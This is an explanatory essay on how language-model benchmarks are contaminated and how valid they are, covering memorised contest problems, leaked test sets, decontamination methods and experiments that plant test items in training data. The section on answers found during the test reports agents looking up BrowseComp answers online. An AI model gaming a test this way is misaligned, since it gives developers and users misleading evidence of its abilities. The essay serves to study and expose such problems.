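Their evidence came from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If age made no difference, the chance that the ten solved problems would all be the older ones is about 1 in 185,000. The newer problems might have been harder, so Narayanan and Kapoor looked at problems from 2021, the year of GPT-4's training cutoff. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September and solved none from after 12 September. A change in difficulty is unlikely to explain such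 a sharp break within about a week. GPT-4 could also produce a link to a problem's contest from the title alone, without internet access.

This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised contest problems, but it doesn't show that the bar result was inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that the bar exam was probably new. OpenAI had also used recent problems for its published Codeforces result, which was very poor. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about OpenAI's other exams, which were publicly available. OpenAI checked for contamination by searching the training data for exact matches to 50-character samples of each question, which would have missed a copy with different names and numbers.

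Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a problem that remains even if every question is new. They argue that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. A model trained on thousands of old questions can therefore answer new ones with much shallower reasoning than a person would need, which is the same narrow generalisation seen in the pencil problems. Professional exams also give most weight to subject knowledge, where language models are strongest. Narayanan and Kapoor did not measure how much this mattered for GPT-4. They recommended studying how professionals use AI for real tasks.

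### Medical advice with a patient in the loop

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford ran a roughly similar experiment with patients instead of professionals. They recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and unanimously chose the right course of action for each on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions for each scenario. The scenarios were new, so no model could have trained on them.

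Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the health service's website. Each group produced 600 responses.

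When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

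During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, so about 26 points of the 60-point drop from 95% to under 35% occurred before the user had a correct suggestion to act on. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the missing symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

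The rest of the drop came after the model had suggested a right answer. A typical conversation contained about two suggested conditions, a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones. The scoring may exaggerate this part of the drop, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. That favours answers that list more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average.

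A medical exam would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the human pass mark of about 60%, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient didn't predict the results much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than people did.

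An exam question presents the relevant symptoms in clear language, but a patient may not know which symptoms are relevant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A licensing exam can leave much of this skill untested because doctors also learn it on the wards.

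A larger study suggests that a chatbot can close part of the gap if it conducts the interview. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) put agents built on Google's Gemini models into the Fitbit app, where 13,917 people described their real symptoms. Participants were randomly assigned to five groups. In one, they steered the conversation themselves, as users of ordinary chatbots do. In the other four, the agent was instructed to draw out more information before listing possible diagnoses, and its lists were about 28% more accurate on average. Those lists also contained the right diagnosis more often than lists by doctors who read the same transcripts, though the doctors couldn't ask questions. The study treated the diagnoses that patients reported getting from their own doctors as the correct answers. It scored the agent's list, not what the patient decided to do, so it addresses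 only the first half of the Oxford breakdown.

Users with medical training may not face the same difficulty. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 medical students in which 77.5% of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without one. Medical students can judge better than most patients which details matter and which suggestions are plausible. The Oxford figures describe untrained people using models from 2024. The Oxford researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but didn't know whether users would benefit.

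### What the labels mean

MedQA has a clear subject, but many benchmarks claim to measure something vaguer, such as "reasoning" or "alignment". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how carefully benchmark makers justify such claims. The study started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts read the remainder and kept 445 papers that introduced a benchmark.

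Of these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but researchers dispute nearly half of those definitions, so only about two in five had a definition that most of the field would accept. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or gave a margin of uncertainty when comparing models, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are rough because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences.

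The reviewers make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to measure, keep other demands (such as a fussy answer format) from affecting the score, and choose items that represent the whole range of the task. If they reuse old questions, they should explain the drawbacks. They should also check for contamination, report uncertainty, study the errors that models make, and explicitly justify why the test measures the ability. For example, the reviewers judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but find it much less clear that it tests "logical reasoning".

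Scores can help show whether a benchmark measures what its label says. If two tests both measure reasoning, they should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity), and a test of something else should rank them differently (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The rankings from reasoning tests matched those from knowledge tests about as closely as they matched one another, so the two labels didn't distinguish separate abilities. A benchmark's scoring method was about twice as strong a predictor as its subject of which other benchmarks gave similar rankings.

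BBQ, a test designed to detect social bias, shows how a test's label can mislead. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on the reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests, and BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

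The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is harder to interpret. The open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and very small models are bad at nearly everything, which alone would make most rankings look alike. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, so rankings on reasoning and knowledge might still differ among models of similar strength.

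### Skill, and the speed of learning it

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, thinks most benchmarks are wrong to measure skill, because a developer can produce almost any skill by supplying enough training data. If two people play chess equally well, one after a month of practice and the other after ten years, a game between them will not show which of them learns faster. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from his organisation ARC Prize, similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

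A test of this kind has to use tasks that nobody could have practised. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed. It judges a model's efficiency on each level against the median for the people who finished that level.

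At the launch, the leading models all scored below 1%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. By 24 July the record was 30.2%, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows, and in September GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these figures for some of the models released since late September:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
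|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

The bottom two models score almost the same on the grid puzzles but 70 points apart on the games, so the games evidently require something that the puzzles don't.

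Some of that may be memory, which depends on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with a minimal scaffold that let it keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories. With the second scaffold, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong.

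Whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person depends on whether prior experience counts. ARC Prize counts a player's actions inside the game, but not the trillions of tokens of pretraining or any practice on similar games during post-training. People also bring years of experience to the test, but a model's training is so much larger, and so different in kind, that nobody has a good way to compare the two. The result does show that Astra can work out an unfamiliar game in few moves, which takes much more than recall.

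Astra's result on the ARC games is a problem for people who dismiss benchmark gains altogether. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that AGI is mathematically impossible and that high scores largely reflect contaminated or faulty tests. Contamination is a poor explanation for success at unpublished games whose rules the player has to discover. But the book's main argument concerns open-ended environments, and the ARC games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize makes the same reservation and says that Astra's result is not proof of AGI.

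### A test that only predicts

One practical reply to these worries is that a test can be useful even if nobody knows which trait it measures. An employer can use a puzzle test to choose staff as long as people who do well on it go on to do the job well. Psychologists call this link predictive validity. On this view, researchers can find out whether a benchmark predicts success at paid work without first agreeing on what "reasoning" is.

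Desai and colleagues' findings give this reply some support. If tests of knowledge and reasoning rank models in nearly the same order, a model's rank on one roughly predicts its rank on the other, so a mislabelled test can still help someone choose a model. Even the bar exam may be useful in this way, if models that score higher on it also draft better contracts.

But a correlation found in people may not hold for machines, so someone has to measure it again. The Oxford study did so for MedQA and found almost no relationship between a model's exam score on a condition and how well people did when they consulted the model about that condition. The study tested only three models, too few to show whether a hospital could use exam scores to choose the most helpful chatbot.

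Training can also break a correlation that once held. In the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, Olmo 3's MuSR score rose after training, but its results on the separate detective puzzles did not improve.

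## How do test questions and answers reach a model?

Spiesberger and colleagues deliberately trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of test items, but they think most such contamination is accidental. Test items can get into the data at any stage of training, and an agent with web access can also find the answers during the test.

### Benchmark files on the open web

Benchmark makers usually post their files on sites where programmers share code and datasets, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Web crawlers that gather pretraining text can pick up the files from these sites. Some makers add a canary string, a unique code that developers can search for in training data, but a person who copies the questions may leave it out.

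Sometimes the text used to make a benchmark is online before the benchmark exists. OpenAI's researchers checked the training data of GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the data contained almost all of four benchmarks made from Wikipedia articles, so they dropped those results. PIQA, a test of practical common sense, came out after they had assembled the data, and its makers kept the answers secret. The data still contained some of the web pages that PIQA's question writers had used.

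A model that has trained on a benchmark file may be able to recite it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four base models, meaning models that have gone through pretraining but not post-training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test. An item counted as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the official answer all matched the original. These are the percentages of items that leaked from five of the 20 benchmarks:

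| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next four in their original order, including a typo ("examble") in one of them. The order suggests that the model trained on a copy of the whole file, but it doesn't show whether a crawler picked up the file or a person added it. A low rate of such recitation doesn't prove that a model never trained on the test, because a model can learn from text that it can't recite in full.

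*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes overlap between large web crawls and benchmarks as "currently inevitable". Some overlap may be inevitable. But DeepSeek's model, which also trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, recited less than a tenth of HumanEval, so contamination on ERNIE's scale is avoidable.

Test questions and answers can reach a model through tutorials, forum answers and blog posts that discuss them, which developers value as training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data of Soofi S, a model from a German research consortium. The data includes 428 billion tokens of code-related web pages, which keep the explanations around the code and which the developers repeated about three times. If such a page discusses a test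 problem, it could teach a model more than the benchmark file would, because it contains the reasoning as well as the answer. Some tests are themselves built from public discussions, such as the coding benchmark SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from bug reports whose fixes are already online.

### Filtering by matching words

Before training a model, developers try to remove test items from its training data, a step called decontamination. The standard method is n-gram matching, where an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. A program lists the n-grams in each test item, searches the training data for them and deletes any text that contains one.

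After training, developers can run the same search and set aside the affected test items instead. GPT-3's researchers did this and compared the model's score on the remaining, clean items with its score on the whole benchmark. Their check flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet in most cases the score barely changed. They concluded that either the check flagged too many items or contamination had little effect. *SciLitLLM* (2024) recounts that OpenAI's later check on GPT-4 also showed negligible differences in score, though it flagged 73% of a US history exam and 39% of the law school admission test.

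This comparison depends on how well the filter detects contaminated items. If reworded copies of the "clean" items are also in the training data, the model has seen both groups, and similar scores on the two don't show that contamination is harmless.

Developers also have to choose how long a matching run must be to count. Requiring a long run misses copies with small edits, while requiring a short one flags ordinary phrases. For its Llama 3 models, Meta looked for matching runs of eight tokens and counted an item as contaminated if a large enough share of it lay inside them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that on some benchmarks, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, this rule flagged too many items to give a useful estimate of how contamination affected scores.

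The results vary widely between collections of training text. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compares 13 benchmarks with two collections, the public Pile and the training data for Meta's first Llama model. In the Pile, six benchmarks showed substantial contamination, which affected about half the items or more in four of them. The researchers found no contamination in the Pile that raised scores on GSM8K, MATH or MBPP, but the Llama data contained a good deal of all three. PIQA and HellaSwag, another common-sense test, were substantially contaminated in both collections. Yet *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports little overlap between these two tests and 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The difference may come partly from how the researchers measured overlap.

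All these figures leave out copies that share little wording with the test. Suppose that a benchmark contains this invented item: "A tank holds 240 litres of water and loses 6 litres every hour through a crack. After how many hours will it be half empty?" The answer is 20. A filter deletes any training text that shares eight consecutive words with the item. Four versions of the question are in the data:

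| Text in the training data | Longest run shared with the item |
|---|---|
| A word-for-word copy | 25 words |
| A tank holds 240 litres of water but loses 6 litres every hour through a hole. After how many hours would it be half empty? | 7 words |
| Water leaks from a cracked 240-litre barrel at 6 litres an hour. If the barrel starts full, when has half of it gone? | 2 words |
| Ein Tank enthält 240 Liter Wasser und verliert durch einen Riss jede Stunde 6 Liter. Nach wie vielen Stunden ist er halb leer? | 1 word |

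The filter deletes only the word-for-word copy. Changing three words out of 25 gets past it. The German version shares almost no text with the original, but a model that has learned both languages can use it. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which training on translated test sets raised scores on the English originals.

Computer programs can differ even more and still do the same job. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a list of nested lists into a single list. The official solution uses a loop to work through a stack of unfinished lists. In Olmo 3's training data, Spiesberger and colleagues found a function that does the same thing by calling itself on each inner list.

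### Searching Olmo 3's data by meaning

They found it by comparing meanings instead of words. An embedding model converts a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* measures how closely they line up:

cos θ = *a* · *b* / ( |*a*| |*b*| )

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total, and looked for the closest matches to each benchmark item. Two texts can have similar embeddings without being duplicates, as when two puzzles have the same setting but different solutions. For the programming tests, the researchers therefore had a language model judge each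 of the closest matches.

For 77.5% of the problems from Codeforces, the programming contest site, at least one of the 100 closest matches was a semantic duplicate. A revised version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), added a second check by a stronger model and put the figure at 76%. When the researchers counted only the closest match, the figure fell to 28.4%. The result depends heavily on how many matches they checked, and they searched only 1% of the pretraining data, so the true share is probably higher.

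Every MBPP problem had a duplicate in the training data. This is to be expected, because programmers have been writing common functions, such as ones that flatten lists, for decades. The researchers estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, so a dataset of two million examples would contain 800 versions of each. Most of the people who wrote them had probably never heard of MBPP. Whether these duplicates count as contamination or as ordinary material for learning to program depends on what the score is used for.

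The search found duplicates for some tests but not for MuSR's murder mysteries. The closest matches had a similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers found no duplicates when they read them. This is partly why they could use MuSR for their training experiments.

The most surprising case was ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers used it to evaluate the model, but their reinforcement learning data contained exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the puzzles (the revised paper says 70%), along with the solutions. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers, and benchmarks are a convenient source of them. Olmo 3's score on the puzzles rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise to the duplicates, but training on other prompts may also have helped, since this stage used about 169,000 in all.

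A benchmark's hidden grading rules may also reach a model. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task never mentions them. This example proves little alone, because a model that knows music theory might supply standard ranges anyway. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that, across 63 tasks, an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in K3.1 Pro's work on nine and in the earlier Kimi K3's work on only one.

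Only the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini can run such a search on their private data. Spiesberger and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since that would penalise its developers for being open. They expect the larger private collections to contain more duplicates, which is plausible.

### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

Developers now reword training text to get more use out of good material. The training data for Soofi S includes rephrased web pages, pages turned into questions and answers, code translated between programming languages, and English text machine-translated into German. If the original text contains a test item, rewording or translating it can produce a semantic duplicate.

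Soofi S also trained on reworded test questions because of a simpler mistake. Many benchmarks come with a separate set of practice questions for training. The consortium collected practice questions from 25 benchmarks, reworded them in English and German, and added them to a late phase of pretraining. Other developers use similar material. But GPQA has no practice questions. Its makers published the whole test as a single set, which Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The consortium's software selected questions by that label, so it collected the GPQA test questions along with the practice questions from other benchmarks.

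Outsiders found the reworded questions in the published data shortly after the model's release in July 2026. Droste and colleagues confirmed the error in a revised report and checked their other sources. Three more benchmarks had the same problem, though the consortium had not reported scores on any of them.

The developers had tracked the model's scores throughout training and seen nothing odd. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a widely used subset of the test, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, and the HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points over the same period. The reworded practice questions made up only about 0.05% of the data pool for that phase. The developers say that slow inflation of scores looks just like real improvement. Nobody can tell from the curve how much of the 11-point rise was genuine. At launch, Soofi S had appeared to beat an Nvidia model with the same architecture by 9.6 points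 on GPQA Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026).

The consortium withdrew its GPQA results and recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared. Its software now selects practice questions from an approved list for each benchmark, which would have prevented the mistake. It also screens the final data for n-gram overlap with the tests, but that would probably have missed these questions because they were reworded or in German.

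Nicolas Flores-Herr, who works on the project, told The Decoder that the incident showed the value of openness, since people found the problem only because the data was public. He has a point, because a closed laboratory that made the same mistake would have seen only a smooth curve.

### Learning from other models and from users

A model can also pick up test items from another model. Developers often train on text written by a stronger model, such as worked solutions to problems. If the stronger model has memorised a test, its output may contain test items, and the new model can learn them even if its developers never downloaded the benchmark. ERNIE recited HumanEval problems, for example, so anyone who collected its unfiltered output as training data might collect those problems too. Few companies publish their training text, so it is hard to find out how common this is. The problem is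 more direct for people who build on a public base model, because they start with whatever it has already memorised.

Cheng and colleagues point out that users may also reveal test items to a model after its release. For example, a researcher who pastes benchmark questions into a chatbot gives them to its developer, who may use the conversation to train the next version.

### Answers found during the test

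Cleaning the training data does not help if a model can look up the answers during the test. Some benchmarks have to allow web access because they measure how well an agent finds information. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of leakage. The search results may reveal that a page belongs to a benchmark, for instance by showing its name or a question number. A page may give context about the question that narrows the search. Or it may contain both the question and the answer, so the agent only has to copy the answer.

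An agent may reach answers in unintended ways, for example by finding a test's answers online. Anthropic corrected its scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, because of such cases. The company already blocked some pages and checked the model's work for signs of cheating, but in March 2026 it announced that an improved check had found more cases. It marked three of them as wrong in the best single-agent run, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

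It found 11 more in a run by several agents working together. This time it blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The agents still got eight of them right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. But the correction covers only the cases that the new check detected, and the original check had missed all of them.

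## How much does seeing the test raise the score?

A test item in the training data inflates a score only if it changes whether the model gets that item right. Suppose that a model has seen a fraction *f* of a benchmark's items in training. It answers a share *m* of those items correctly, and a share *g* of the items it has not seen. Its score is

score = *f* · *m* + (1 − *f*) · *g*

If a model has seen 30% of a test's questions and gets 95% of those right, but only 60% of the rest, it scores 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60, or 70.5%. On a new test of the same difficulty, it would score 60%.

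The extra 10.5 points equal *f*(*m* − *g*), so even a large overlap adds little when *m* is close to *g*. If the model got 62% of the seen items right instead of 95%, the same overlap would add only 0.6 points. Strong models also have less to gain. If a model would get 95% of the items right anyway, having seen 30% of them can add at most 1.5 points.

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* calls the difference between a model's scores on the whole test and on its clean items the estimated performance gain, and finds that it was often larger than developers had reported. It also varies a great deal between tests. Meta's filter flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports virtually no gain from them. On the common-sense tests PIQA and HellaSwag, Meta's estimates ran as high as 8 and 14 points, as Sebastian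 Bordt and colleagues note in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*

Flagged items may also be easier than clean ones, for instance because many web pages discuss their subjects. To measure the effect of exposure alone, researchers have to add randomly chosen test items to the training data themselves.

### Planting questions in the pretraining data

Bordt and colleagues did this with four models of between 124 million and 1.6 billion parameters, which are the weights that training adjusts. They pooled questions from seven benchmarks in which the model chooses between given answers. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted others word for word at random points, between four and 144 times each. They also removed near-duplicates, because otherwise a planted question could have given away the answer to a held-out one. These are the percentages of questions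 that the models answered correctly:

| Parameters | Not in the data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Adding four copies of the test questions to the training text raised the 774-million-parameter model's score from 49% to 65%, although four copies of 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.01% of that text. The researchers estimate that a single copy could add up to 3 points.

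Each model in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that DeepMind's researchers recommended in 2022 after work on a model called Chinchilla. At other ratios, larger models gain more from seeing the test, while more training text reduces the gain. When all the models trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. Twelve copies raised the smallest model's score by 18 points when it trained on twice the recommended amount of text, but gave it no measurable advantage at 15 times the recommended amount.

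### Forgetting

The advantage disappeared because the model forgot the questions. Bordt and colleagues planted questions in one early stretch of the smallest model's training, then continued training on fresh text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the amount the Chinchilla ratio recommends for a model this size, the model still had an advantage on every group of planted questions. After five times that amount, it had none, even on the questions planted 144 times.

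The advantage disappeared completely only when the model trained on new text. When it cycled through the same 100 million tokens instead, forgetting levelled off while some of the advantage remained.

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard feature of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the learning rate (the size of a training step) is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − γλ. After *T* steps at constant settings, the direct contribution of an old update has shrunk to a share

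(1 − γλ)ᵀ

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. The small model forgot faster than this formula implies, and it forgot even without weight decay, presumably because later updates also overwrite earlier ones.

Larger models forget too, but it takes more training text. The researchers took a half-trained OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four benchmarks, four times each. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then continued its normal training for 13% of the remaining steps, and 87% of that gain disappeared. In a related model with about a sixth of the parameters, the gain faded in the same pattern over about a sixth as much text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also reports, for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, that more copies raise scores further and that the gains fade.

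*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. A 1-billion-parameter model did not retain test questions that appeared only in the first quarter of its training. It retained more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. Bordt and colleagues had found that models retained evenly spaced copies best, so it is unclear whether late or regular exposure matters more, but both experiments show that the effect of early copies fades. In *Hubble*, one copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and a trivia test for models trained on 100 billion tokens. The same number of copies had a weaker effect on models trained on five times as much text.

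### Reciting a whole solution

To do well on a multiple-choice test, a model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it has to write out a solution and arrive at the right answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH's 5,000 test problems and their solutions.

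With up to about ten copies of the test in their training text, the models solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated models did. With around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than the 0.01% that raised the score of Bordt's model by 16 points. A model evidently needs much more exposure to recite a long solution than to prefer one answer option.

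The researchers then reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, and accuracy fell to almost zero, even for models that had trained on 316 copies. This is good evidence that the models were reciting memorized solutions. It is weaker evidence that leaked solutions can never teach anything, because the uncontaminated models also scored almost zero. Models this small cannot do competition mathematics, so they had no real skill for the solutions to improve.

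Recitation also breaks down easily when a model picks its tokens more randomly, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it samples according to its own probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but it cut the scores of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, to about the level of models that had never been trained on the test.

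The length of the solution explains much of this. Suppose a model picks each token of a memorised solution with probability 0.99. It will get through 100 tokens without a slip 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but through 400 tokens only about 2% of the time. A model that understands the problem can phrase a step differently and carry on, whereas one that is reciting may be unable to recover from a slip. At 316 copies, raising the temperature to 1 removed about 45% of the largest model's accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400. With enough copies, the probability the model gives to each memorised token rises as the solution goes on, and length then hardly matters at low temperatures.

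One copy did leave a trace. The researchers measured each model's loss on the official solutions, a number that is lower when the model finds the text more predictable. They fitted it with the formula

*L* = *E* + *C*₀ · *C*^(−α)

where *C* is the computing power spent on training and *E* is a floor that no amount of computing power can break through. The floor was 3.59 for clean data and 0.03 with 316 copies. Almost every model that had trained on even one copy was already below the clean floor. Taken literally, this means that unlimited training on clean text could not make up for a single copy of the test. That conclusion extrapolates a long way from very small models, however, and it concerns how predictable the solutions were. The models with one copy still could not produce them.

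### Dose and capacity

Four copies of a question added 16 points in one of these experiments, while 144 copies added nothing in another. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, explain both results with an idea borrowed from medicine, the relation between dose and response. The dose is the share of the training data that consists of test items:

dose = copies × tokens in the test ÷ tokens in the training data

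According to *The Contamination Paradox*, how much the score rises depends on the model's capacity, meaning its number of parameters, and on its incentive to memorise the test, meaning how much memorising it would lower the training loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all the text. Memorising a test that makes up 2% of the text lowers that average noticeably, while memorising one that makes up a millionth of it hardly does. Adding fresh text to the training data therefore reduces the rise in the score, while adding parameters to the model increases it.

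The account fits the experiments on small models well but is harder to apply to the largest ones. The MATH test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so a developer who trains on 30 trillion tokens would need more than 400,000 copies for it to make up 2% of the training data, the share at which Schaeffer's largest model began to recite it. A much bigger model would need a smaller share, but nobody has published a measurement of how much smaller. ERNIE-5.5-Flash could write out 96% of the HumanEval programming problems, so it must have trained on enough copies to recite them, but outsiders do not know how many.

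The effect also depends on when in training the model sees the test. In *Hubble*, the same number of copies had very different effects depending on whether they appeared in the first or last quarter of training.

### Gains that return in post-training

*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) complicates the reassuring idea that a model will forget a few copies of a test seen early in training. It describes four models of between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters that received another 25 billion tokens of pretraining. The first 2 billion included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items. By the end, the advantage from seeing the tests had shrunk, in some cases almost to zero.

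The researchers then gave these models and uncontaminated ones the same post-training, which contained no test items, and the advantage came back. After training on worked examples, the contaminated models did better only on the two leaked tests, but after reinforcement learning they also did better on related tests that had not leaked. They had evidently retained something from the leaked items even after it stopped affecting their scores.

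Schaeffer and colleagues got a different result when they trained their models further on MATH's practice problems. This lowered the loss on the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of them, but raised it for models that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models were getting better at unfamiliar problems while forgetting the solutions they had memorised. The two studies may not really conflict, because they differ in many ways. Schaeffer's models were much smaller, and these experiments measured how well the models predicted the official solutions, not how many answers they got right.

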